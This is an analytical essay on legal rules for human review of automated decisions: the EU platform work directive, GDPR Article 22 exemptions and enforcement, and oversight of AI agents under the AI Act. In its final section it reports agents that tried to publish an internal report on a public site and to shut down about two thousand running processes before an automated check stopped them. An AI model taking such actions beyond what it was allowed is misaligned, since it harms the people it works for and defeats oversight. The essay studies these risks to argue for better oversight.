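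The directive also forbids platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising overseers for doing their job. For staff like those in the Polish job centres, such a ban would help only partly, because having to justify every correction is discouraging even when nobody is punished. A platform could avoid this problem by requiring overseers to justify approvals too.

### Explanation, review and deadlines

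Article 11 entitles workers to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system has "taken or supported". They can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority for the task. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

The words "or supported" in the Directive mean that a driver can get an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. This removes much of the incentive Uber had in the Dutch courts to exaggerate human involvement. In California, by contrast, genuine human involvement ends the duty to explain.

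A worker or their representative may also ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must answer in writing within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The deadline for correction is also two weeks but, oddly, it runs from when the platform adopts the decision. A driver who asks for a review on day ten may therefore receive the answer on day 24, ten days after the platform should have corrected the decision. National laws could fix this by counting both deadlines from the request.

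The article's heading is "Human review", but its text requires only that "the digital labour platform" respond. A platform might try to have a language model write the response. The heading, the recitals and the duty to provide a contact person all weigh against allowing this, but Brazil's experience suggests that national legislators should put the word "human" in the provision itself.

### Consent, contracts and self-employment

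A worker cannot waive the right to a human decision by consent or contract, because Article 10(5) has no exception for either. Under Recital 39, platforms should not process workers' data on the basis of consent. Unions and platforms cannot bargain the right away either. They may agree on different arrangements for matters such as health and safety and consultation, but for human oversight and review the directive allows only more specific rules that protect workers' data.

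Workers can still lose some of the protection because of their status. Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint rules. They keep the right to a human decision under Article 10(5) but lose the directive's rights to an explanation, a contact person and a review within two weeks. A platform that can no longer rely on a contract to avoid those duties may argue that its drivers are independent businesses. The directive makes that argument harder by presuming an employment relationship, which the platform must disprove, where the facts indicate direction and control.

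Subcontracting may also let platforms avoid human review. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call subcontracting a structural problem in German food delivery, and they support requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. The directive requires countries to give subcontracted workers the same protection but lets each country decide how. If a platform removes a courier from its app and his subcontractor then dismisses him for having no work, the two companies can blame each other, much as the Austrian energy supplier and the credit agency did.

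### Four countries on time

A directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country has passed its own law. Only four member states met the deadline to do so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, namely Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with those three.

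About half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had to press the federal government for a draft. The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) that the Commission urged governments on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Foodinho's couriers work in a country that met the deadline, but the Netherlands, where Uber's drivers work, missed it.

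Once countries have passed their laws, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on human decisions and review as far as they concern data protection, with the same maximum fines as under the GDPR. The Commission must review how the directive is working by 2 December 2029. California's regulator will receive its first figures in April 2028, but businesses only have to report things like how many risk assessments they carried out, not how many people opted out or appealed, or how many won.

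### One closed account

Suppose that in March 2027 fraud-detection software flags a ride-hailing driver because a faulty GPS chip in his phone makes his trips look fake.

In Los Angeles, the company can let software close the driver's account that night. The decision is significant because it denies him a contracting opportunity. The company is unlikely to want suspected fraudsters to opt out of fraud detection, and the CPPA removed a proposed exception for security and fraud prevention, so the company will offer an appeal instead. The driver can send the reviewer a receipt from a phone repair shop, and the reviewer must have the power to reinstate him. He may struggle to find out that the GPS data caused the problem, because the company may withhold certain information about fraud prevention. He also earns nothing while he waits. The CPPA notes that other requirements under the act use a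 45-day timeline, and an appeal that took that long would cost him more than six weeks' income.

These rules do not help the driver if an employee with the necessary knowledge and authority looked at the file before the company closed the account. He has already had a review, although the reviewer may not have known about the phone or asked about it.

In Milan, software may flag the account, but a person has to decide whether to block it, and the driver can keep working until then. If that person closes the account, the driver must receive written reasons by the time he loses access. He can then call the contact person, mention the phone and ask for a review, which the platform has to answer within two weeks. If he is a business user, he doesn't get these later steps, so the outcome depends on how carefully the first person looked at his case.

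Under the rules as written, the driver in Milan is clearly better off. The difference is largest if both companies' reviewers are slow, because the burden of the delay falls on the driver in Los Angeles and on the platform in Milan.

### Cost and speed

California employers opposed the rules from the start. In February 2025 comments, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), called the rules overreaching and burdensome and asked to limit opt-outs to decisions made without human involvement. The agency largely granted this request in May. It expected the narrower draft to save businesses about $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). That implies first-year costs would fall from about $3.5 billion to $1.3 billion, but these figures also include cybersecurity audits and risk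 assessments, so they don't show what human review alone would cost.

When the agency adopted the rules, CalChamber still predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy". The agency's general counsel, Phil Laird, replied that the rules gave consumers meaningful rights and businesses practical ways to comply. His point about compliance is hard to dispute, since a business can offer an opt-out, offer an appeal, or involve a competent employee in the decision. CalChamber's objection would have been stronger against the 2024 draft, which covered many decisions that employees made with the help of a score.

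The platforms' better objection to the directive is that some suspensions can't wait. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has assaulted her, the platform should stop him from picking up anyone else. Article 10(5) has no emergency exception, so a human must decide even an hour-long suspension. But an employee on call can make this decision in a few minutes, and a company that sends strangers to pick people up at night should have someone on call anyway.

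A large platform can manage the workload of human review. Foodinho's software and staff blocked or deactivated about 165 accounts a day in 2022. If each review took 15 minutes (an invented figure), reviewing them all would take about 41 hours a day, or the work of five to six people at a company with tens of thousands of couriers. Some blocks were for expired documents, and a platform can reduce the number of these by warning couriers a week before their documents expire.

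The burden is heavier for a small platform, because keeping one person available at all hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, however few accounts they block. The EU's legislators told governments in recital 70 to avoid unnecessary burdens on small companies, but did not exempt those companies from Article 10(5). A better rule might have let software suspend an account for a few hours when someone could be in danger, provided that a human then decided and the platform paid the worker for lost time if the suspicion proved wrong.

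## How often exemptions decide the outcome

There is no known count of how often the exemptions in Article 22 leave people without a human review. Researchers and law firms have counted fines and rulings, which can show how often an exemption settled a dispute but leave out exemptions that nobody disputed. Among 18 court rulings and regulators' decisions on platform work and credit, an exemption was at issue in five and cleared a company of breaching Article 22 in one. Survey evidence suggests that many people never get a review because they don't ask for one.

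### Counting fines and rulings

The earliest count, *The GDPR enforcement fines at glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2021), found no fines that cited Article 22. It covered the 294 cases in a law firm's online archive, as of 24 September 2020, that came with an official document. Two thirds of these cited Article 5 (general principles), Article 6 (the legal basis for using data) or both.

The sample covered about 73% of the archive, and German decisions were probably underrepresented. Ruohonen and Hjerppe thought the absence of Article 22 pointed to differing legal interpretations across Europe. Timing may explain it better, because the GDPR had applied for only 28 months and the first Dutch judgment on Uber's deactivations came five months later.

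*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a much larger set of more than 70 cases from 18 European countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The cases consist of 19 court rulings and more than 50 documents from data protection authorities, all published by April 2022.

The 50 documents include opinions and general guidance, so this is not a count of violations or even of disputes. Some of the cases were also decided on grounds other than Article 22. According to the report's introduction, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?* (2022), authorities and courts in France and Sweden stopped schools from using facial recognition because the processing had no legal basis and was disproportionate. They did not analyse whether Article 22 applied.

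Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna also presented the main findings of their report in a slide deck, *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*. The slides illustrate the scope test with the Uber and Ola cases and a Portuguese decision on software that supervises university exams. For the exemptions they cite only one ruling, on Mevaluate's reputation scores, which an Italian court decided under older law. They name no case under the contract exemption and only raise a question about recruitment. Slides leave things out, but Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna would probably have mentioned a clear ruling on the contract exemption in recruitment if their review had found one.

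The databases have since grown. The law firm CMS runs the best-known one, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 3,062 fines up to 1 March 2026. Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker* reproduces the list with the articles cited. Of the 117 fines numbered 2789 to 2905, one cites Article 22, along with six other articles. It is a €200 fine from 2021 against a self-employed person in the Czech Republic.

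At that rate, the whole database would contain about 26 such fines. This is a rough guess, because 48 of the 117 fines are Czech, so the block is hardly typical of Europe. Searching by article also misses relevant cases. Eight of the 117 entries list no article, including the Hamburg fine over automated credit card refusals. CMS believes the true number of cases is considerably higher than the number in its database, since national rules differ on whether authorities publish their decisions.

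Fines are also a poor measure, because only six of the 18 decisions on platform work and credit were fines. The Future of Privacy Forum found that when authorities held an automated process unlawful, they nearly always ordered specific changes too, such as stopping the practice or deleting the data. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that researchers have nevertheless concentrated on fines, and that only one paper had empirical data from the courts.

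### What settled 18 cases

The disputes over platform work and credit in the Netherlands, Italy, Austria and Germany, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, can be sorted by the point that settled each one, most of them easily. For Deliveroo, the compliance website Conformally lists Article 22(3) among the provisions breached, but not the ban on automated decisions. This implies that the Italian authority accepted an exemption and found the safeguards missing, as it did with Foodinho.

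| What settled the case | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scope test | 8 | Uber, February 2021; Uber, March 2021; Ola, March 2021; two Uber appeals and one Ola appeal, 2023; SCHUFA at the Court of Justice, 2023; Uber fine, 2026 |
| Exemption refused | 1 | KSV1870, 2025 |
| Exemption accepted, safeguards missing | 3 | Foodinho, 2021 and 2024; Deliveroo, 2021 |
| Exemption accepted, safeguards adequate | 1 | Unsere Wasserkraft, 2025 |
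| Secrecy alone | 5 | Uber penalty payments, 2023; Berlin credit card fine, 2023; Dun & Bradstreet, 2025; Hamburg credit card fine, 2025; SCHUFA in Wiesbaden, 2025 |

An exemption was at issue in five of the 18 cases. In four of those, the company successfully relied on one. Three of these four companies were still found to have breached Article 22 because they had not provided the safeguards. The fourth, the Austrian energy supplier, was not found to have breached it.

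Some of these classifications are debatable. The Uber fine belongs in the second row if Uber invoked an exemption, but the Dutch authority has not disclosed whether it did. The Berlin authority cited Article 22(3), so it probably assumed that an exemption applied, and the Hamburg authority may have done the same. If all three cases moved, exemptions would have been at issue in eight of the 18.

Even then, it is hard to attribute the lack of review to the exemptions, because Foodinho and Unsere Wasserkraft both relied on the contract only as a fallback. Neither company had decided, on the basis of the exemption, to offer review on request instead of advance review.

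These 18 decisions were selected rather than sampled, so the proportions can't be generalized to Europe as a whole. Six of them involve Uber. The proportions change if we count companies instead of decisions, with exemptions at issue for four companies out of ten. The set leaves out Mevaluate, the Berlin solar firm and the Brazilian drivers, whose cases fell under other provisions. It also leaves out three German rulings on remedies for credit scores, which would mostly have added to the first row.

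A Swedish case would add to the last row. In March 2022, Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank for not properly explaining its automated credit decisions. According to Mike, Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information. The authority also wanted to know which circumstances always led to a refusal.

### Exemptions that nobody disputes

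Suppose two banks use automated systems to refuse loans, and both satisfy the contract exemption. At the first, a loan officer reconsiders any refusal that a customer disputes and reverses the bad ones. At the second, customers never find out that they can ask for a review. The exemption has removed human review before the decision at both banks, but only the second bank's customers get no review at all. Neither bank has been the subject of a complaint to the regulator or a ruling, so a database of fines and judgments would not show this difference.

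Enforcement records cannot show how often exemptions displace human review, mainly because a lender can rely on an exemption thousands of times a day without anyone objecting. Older guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator, practically invited lenders to do so. *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, which predates the 2025 Act, illustrates the contract exemption with a lender that decides on a loan application using an automatically generated credit score. The ICO considered the decision covered if it was necessary for the contract, even though a separate credit agency had calculated the score. A lender that followed this guidance would not have appeared in the case law.

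Exemptions may be far more important than five cases in 18 suggests, but the other gaps are hidden too. For example, a bank whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal tells its customers that a person made the decision, so they have even less reason to complain about automation. This kind of nominal review could be more or less common than the use of exemptions. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind go unreported, so the share of rulings that involve an exemption could be higher or lower than the share of missing reviews that exemptions cause.

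### What would answer the question

Companies already have most of the information. A lender could report how many serious decisions its software made alone and which exemption the lender relied on, along with its figures on review requests, waiting times and reversals.

The EU already requires something similar from online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online intermediaries, platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must tell the user why, whether they used automated means and how to appeal. Users have at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". All but small platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, what they decided, the median time they took and how many of their original decisions they reversed.

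Those reports could give a rough idea of how many people appeal when a company tells them clearly that they can. They would be an imperfect guide to loans or jobs, because having a comment deleted matters much less than being refused a mortgage, and appealing the deletion may take only a few clicks. The reporting duty would still be easy to extend to lenders and employers, since a bank that can count its refusals can also count how many it reverses.

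Reversal rates, however, cover only the decisions people appeal. If 100 people appeal and reviewers reverse 30 of the decisions, nobody learns how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. People who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, or they may have known less about their rights.

To find out how often refusals are wrong, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of refusals, including undisputed ones, and have competent people decide them again. If about 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of roughly 460 files is enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At half an hour per file, that would take 230 hours, or only about six weeks for one person.

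A regulator's questions can reveal possible problems without an audit or a taxpayer's lawsuit. The Dutch data protection authority asked how the tax office, the Belastingdienst, uses software to select people for checks. The tax office summarised the authority's concerns in its published response. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax office had not yet been able to prove that it did.

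Registers are less useful when nobody enforces them. In 2024 the Dutch audit office found that only 5% of the government's AI systems were in the official algorithm register (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The Netherlands had set up the register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms helped flag people as potential fraudsters and thousands were wrongly accused. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office said there was also "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because public bodies then avoid the stricter EU rules.

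### Who knows about the right, and who complains

The best evidence on awareness is a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026. The research firm Invior ran it a year earlier, sending a questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel and receiving 1,480 complete responses. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026), 37% of respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% knew they could have it corrected or deleted. Even in the most digitally skilled group, 40% thought they had no right to human oversight.

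True awareness is probably lower than 63%. People who join a citizens' panel and then answer a questionnaire about algorithms are likely to be better informed than those who don't. The list of rights also included an invented one, the "right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed it existed, so some of those who recognised the real right must have been guessing.

A standard correction for guessing assumes that people who didn't know the real right chose it as often as respondents in general chose the false one. On that assumption, about 41% knew the real right. This estimate may be too low, because the false right sounds rather like Article 22, and some people who half remembered the real one may have chosen it.

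Knowing about the right also doesn't help people who don't realise that software was involved. When the survey described someone who has waited a long time for social housing and never gets invited to a viewing, although others do, only 36% of respondents thought that an algorithm was probably the cause. Only 39% suspected an algorithm behind repeated rejections by large employers. The Dutch authority had based the housing example on a real applicant, Jason, who requested his data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage.

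The survey also asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. About 19%, or roughly 280 people, said yes. Their examples included rejected job applications, blocked accounts and refused loans. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 39% complained to nobody and 5% contacted the data protection authority. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could and 27% did not know where or how. Another 20% did not think the matter serious enough, and 18% saw no point.

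The 44% figure is surprisingly high, and it suggests that many people will object once they notice that something is wrong. However, these answers are about unexplained decisions, which software did not necessarily make, and a complaint is not the same as a request for human review. The 5% who went to the authority were only about 14 people in the whole survey, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but such a small number shows why a regulator's files are a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

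### How 500 errors become 30 reviews

In a hypothetical example, software makes 10,000 decisions a day under a valid exemption, and 5% of them, or 500, wrongly go against the person concerned. If 60% of those people know that they can ask for human review, and one in ten of those who know does ask, only 30 of the 500 errors reach a human reviewer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Errors that reach a human |
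|---|---|
| 60% know, and one in ten of them asks | 30 of 500 |
| 41% know, after the correction for guessing | About 21 of 500 |
| Everyone knows, and one in ten asks | 50 of 500 |
| 60% know, and half of them ask | 150 of 500 |
| 44% of all those wronged ask, the survey's rate of complaints to organisations | 220 of 500 |
| 60% know and one in ten asks, but only 2% of decisions are wrong | 12 of 200 |

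Awareness of the right matters less than willingness to use it. An information campaign that told everyone about the right would raise the number of errors reviewed only from 30 to 50, whereas the number would rise to 150 if half of those who already know were willing to ask. A company can do a lot to increase that willingness by putting a button for requesting review in the refusal itself.

The figure of 220 reviews in the most optimistic row is probably too high, because the Dutch respondents had noticed an adverse decision and remembered it. Someone like Jason, who is never invited, sees no decision to object to. Human review also doesn't guarantee a correction. If reviewers wrongly confirm half of the bad decisions they see, only 15 of the 30 reviews would lead to a correction.

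In the same example, if the company had no exemption and employees had to examine every decision in advance, they would need to catch only 6% of the errors to do as well as a perfect review on request. They might manage that even when tired, though checking every decision would be far more expensive. But if they merely confirm the software's decisions, they catch no errors, and the company won't offer anyone a second look because it will believe it is outside Article 22. In that case, the 500 people wronged would be better off under a valid exemption with a working review.

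### Other reasons why review is rare

Scope, meaning whether Article 22 covers a decision at all, is the strongest alternative to the exemptions as an explanation for the outcomes. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), first published in 2019, describes the 1995 version of the rule as a "dead letter" and predicts that Article 22 would not be applied much in practice either. It notes that much software supports human judgment instead of replacing it, and so seems to escape the ban. Eight of the 18 cases concerned scope, which fits this view, although companies lost most of them. The prediction looks weaker now that the Dutch authority has fined Uber €825 million under the article.

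A case outside the scope of Article 22 may still have had human review. If a loan officer really considered the application, the applicant has had what the article is meant to secure. People go without review because of scope only where the human involvement was nominal and nobody found out, or where the authorities considered the decision's effect too slight for the article to apply.

On the second point, Mike proposes a distinction that would bring more decisions within the article. Being passed over for one opportunity is usually not significant, but a flag or lower ranking that changes someone's standing in a system also affects their later chances. Several small automated steps can also together have a significant effect. For example, a courier who is passed over for one delivery loses a few euros, but a drop in their score may keep them off the good shifts for weeks.

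The AI Act may help some people whose cases fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including credit scoring. That right applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one, but Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) notes that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions within Article 22. A borrower whose loan officer relied on a score could therefore have a claim to an explanation under the AI Act, though she would still have no right to a second decision.

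For people who do fall within Article 22, not asking for a review is probably a bigger obstacle than any legal rule. The Dutch survey supports this fairly directly, since 37% were unaware of the right and many of those who did not complain were unsure whether or where they could. The exemptions still contribute, because ignorance of the right does harm only where people have to ask for a review. The exemption and the ignorance therefore cause the missing review together, and it makes little sense to treat either as the real cause.

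Regulators can't make up for this by handling individual complaints. Complaints to the Dutch authority rose by 75% in a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). The authority intervened in about a third of them, usually by explaining the rules to the organisation or helping to settle the matter, and carried out 29 deeper investigations into Dutch organisations. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, saw the increase as a sign that people know their rights better, but was concerned that many organisations respond poorly when people try to exercise those rights.

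Fines are rarer still. Between 2018 and 2023 the Netherlands imposed them in 0.03% of cases, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. In July 2026 the Board warned that the volume of complaints, partly driven by AI, was stretching the authorities. Other regulators avoid fines too. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence* cites interviews with case officers at the British regulator, which showed that limited resources affected its priorities and its preference for cooperation over confrontation. Ruohonen and Hjerppe noted that authorities employed few engineers, and engineers are the people who could establish whether a human had changed anything.

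Complaints to companies and complaints to regulators also depend on each other. CMS considers complaints one of the most important triggers of enforcement, so a right that few people know about will rarely come to a regulator's attention. Companies that don't expect an investigation have little reason to pay for reviewers. Reviews could therefore stay rare for a long time even if every exemption were removed.

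The uncertainty over fines is a weaker explanation. PPC Land reports that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. That percentage measures the value of the fines, not the number of cases, and a few very large fines dominate it. In March 2026, for instance, a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine and sent the case back to the regulator. Uber is contesting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024 as well as the latest one.

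A company that expects to overturn its fine, or at least delay paying it for years, may feel less pressure to hire reviewers. But most fines in the CMS database are small, and a lender comparing a €300,000 fine with the salaries of a few competent employees will look mainly at how likely anyone is to complain.

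## What the record predicts for oversight of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, without a person approving each step. The main legal response to the risks is an oversight mandate, a duty to keep people able to supervise, correct or stop the system whether or not anyone asks. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed mandate so far, and it has no exemption for consent or contracts. The disputes over Article 22 therefore suggest that other weaknesses will undermine the mandate most. Companies will argue that the rule doesn't cover their agent and take advantage of the years before it applies, and their reviewers will approve whatever they are shown.

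### The duties and their dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on software too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. All of these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

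Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles lets the affected person demand that a human reconsider her case. A company can comply with Article 14 even if no human has looked at her file. The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

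High-risk systems are mainly those intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Most agents do other work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's API. An agent can therefore ruin a shop by wiping its order database without anyone breaching Article 14.

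The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The late standards are a fair reason for some delay, since companies can't easily follow unfinished standards.

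The same law softened the duty to train staff in using AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) points out that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. For other agents, the softer duty makes up most of the Act's rules on the people in charge of them.

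A grace period lengthens the delay for older systems. Those already on the market have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers of agents replace the underlying model every few months, so their grace period may be short if regulators treat a new model as a significant change. Otherwise, it could last for years.

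### Leaving the high-risk category

Under Article 6(3), a developer can exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make. A program that sorts school applications by year group qualifies, but one that scores or ranks them probably doesn't.

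The developer decides whether its own system is exempt from high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the conditions for exemption narrowly. A system that profiles people can never qualify, and a system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than prepare for the assessment. Adding a human does not exempt a system either, because human involvement has no effect on whether a use is high-risk. It can only help to show that the software's task is minor.

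This is a clear improvement on Article 22, under which Uber could defend itself for years by describing its Risk team. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a company will have to argue about what its software does, which is easier to check than an employee's reasoning.

Developers who use the exit must also record why and register the system in an EU database. According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission tried and failed to abolish this registration in the Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that developers now have to publish less information, which will make systems harder to track. Researchers can still count the database entries, but they have no way to count uses of the exemptions in Article 22.

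General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the Act classifies systems by their developer's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent would count as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer who uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose may take on the developer's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

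As a result, developers will probably prohibit customers from using their agents for recruitment, credit and benefits, and some customers will probably do so anyway. A small employer that asks a general-purpose agent to "find me the five best of these applicants" is unlikely to know that the request may have made it the provider of a high-risk AI system.

### Speed and volume

The Austrian data protection authority accepted that an energy supplier had to automate its refusals because of the volume of cases, and that argument looks even stronger for AI agents. If a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day (an invented figure) and checking each one takes a minute, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. Under Article 22, the company could argue that this makes automation necessary for its contracts. Article 14 has no such exemption, but the company can also cite volume when arguing about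 how much oversight is "appropriate and proportionate".

Users already behave as if they accept it. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation it gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. (Claude made these classifications from what it could see, so they miss any review that happened later in a customer's own systems.)

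Nobody needs to check every action, so the argument from volume has the same flaw as before. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company running 1,000 actions a day would have eight to review, which would take one person 40 minutes at five minutes each. The sample contains a lot of programming, and an agent that handles payments or contracts would take more irreversible actions. But even if the share were 5%, reviewing them would take about four hours a day, which the company could probably manage.

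### Standing permission

Consent under Article 22 has to name the decision, but people who use agents generally authorise acts they couldn't list in advance.

Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, soon go from approving each action to approving all of them in advance. In early 2026, the agent asked before every action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

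In August the company stopped asking for approval by default on most of its individual and team plans. An automated check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Experienced users of Claude Code had largely replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Watching and stepping in is sensible for a programmer who has the work on her screen and a backup of her files. It offers little to a job applicant assessed by someone else's agent, because she can't watch the agent work.

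Agents may also give consent on people's behalf. Suppose a woman tells her agent to find the cheapest loan, and while she is at work it fills in ten lenders' forms, ticking the box on each that says "software alone will decide". She chose the agent but never saw that sentence, so it is hard to call her consent specific or informed. A lender that relied on it would have a weak case, though it might be unable to tell who had ticked the box.

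### A chain without a decision

Article 22 applies to a "decision", and an agent's work may not contain an obvious one. For example, an agent might search, discard some results, rank the others, and write to three people but never to the fourth.

In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, Davis and Schwemer (2023) considered a simpler version of this problem, in which a tool finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. They argued that a "decision" should include a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone, because otherwise an organisation could automate nearly everything and put a person at the end of the process. They acknowledged the objection that this reading leaves the word "solely" with very little effect. Six months later, in the SCHUFA ruling, the court took a similar but narrower view of credit scores.

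Mike's view that small automated steps can add up to a significant effect takes the idea further. One of his examples is Ola's deductions from drivers' pay, which were modest one at a time. Another is the Austrian employment service, whose software sorted job seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Counsellors gave the most intensive help to the middle group. The software didn't stop anyone's benefits, but being placed in the bottom group reduced a person's support and stayed on file. (The data protection authority found the system unlawful, and a court reversed that because it had a basis in statute.)

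Mike expects regulators and courts to look at the substance of a process if a company splits it into small steps so that no single step is decisive. He thinks claimants will struggle more with evidence than with the law. That seems right for agents too. An agent can log every step, so the evidence may well exist, but the company holds it. An agent may also take a different route each time, so one applicant's log proves little about how it treated another.

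The AI Act handles chains of actions better than Article 22 does. Under the European Commission's draft, an agent's linked actions count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if some of the parts would be exempt on their own. A developer therefore would not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a recruitment agent into separate parts that read applications, sort them and write letters. But Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation only of a "decision", so an applicant who never heard back may still have to show that there was one.

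### When it is too late to review

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a week later, but agents can also delete, publish, pay and sign, which can be harder to reverse. Anthropic describes two actions by its own agents that its automated check stopped. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. If either action had gone through, a reviewer who read about it the next morning could have done very little.

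Replacing advance review with review on request therefore does more harm with AI agents than with credit decisions. A loan applicant mostly loses time, but once an agent has published someone's medical file, a right to contest the publication does not help them.

Article 14 fits this problem better than Article 22(3) because it requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system while it is running. But someone has to be paying attention to stop it in time. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong, so a stop button protects third parties only if the agent pauses before it does anything irreversible.

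### Other people's rights

Article 22 and an oversight mandate differ most in whom they protect. Article 22 protects the person the software makes a decision about, and it makes some sense to let her waive advance review because she bears most of the risk. An oversight mandate protects people who may never have used the agent. For example, a hospital can accept the risk of its scheduling agent's mistakes for itself but not for its patients.

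That is a good reason for Article 14 to have no consent exemption, and it limits what the Article 22 cases can predict. Foodinho successfully claimed that its contracts required automation, but this doesn't show whether a company could do the same under a law without that exemption. The behaviour of companies and reviewers is more likely to carry over. Many of the disputes over platform work and credit were about whether Article 22 applied at all, and a company facing the AI Act can make the same kind of argument or, where it can't, appoint an overseer who never objects.

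Human oversight may also weaken the individual's rights. Mike reports an argument by the scholar Sarra that if a company follows Article 14, its decisions may fall outside Article 22 because a competent human is involved. The applicant would then lose her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and would keep only her right to an explanation under Article 86.

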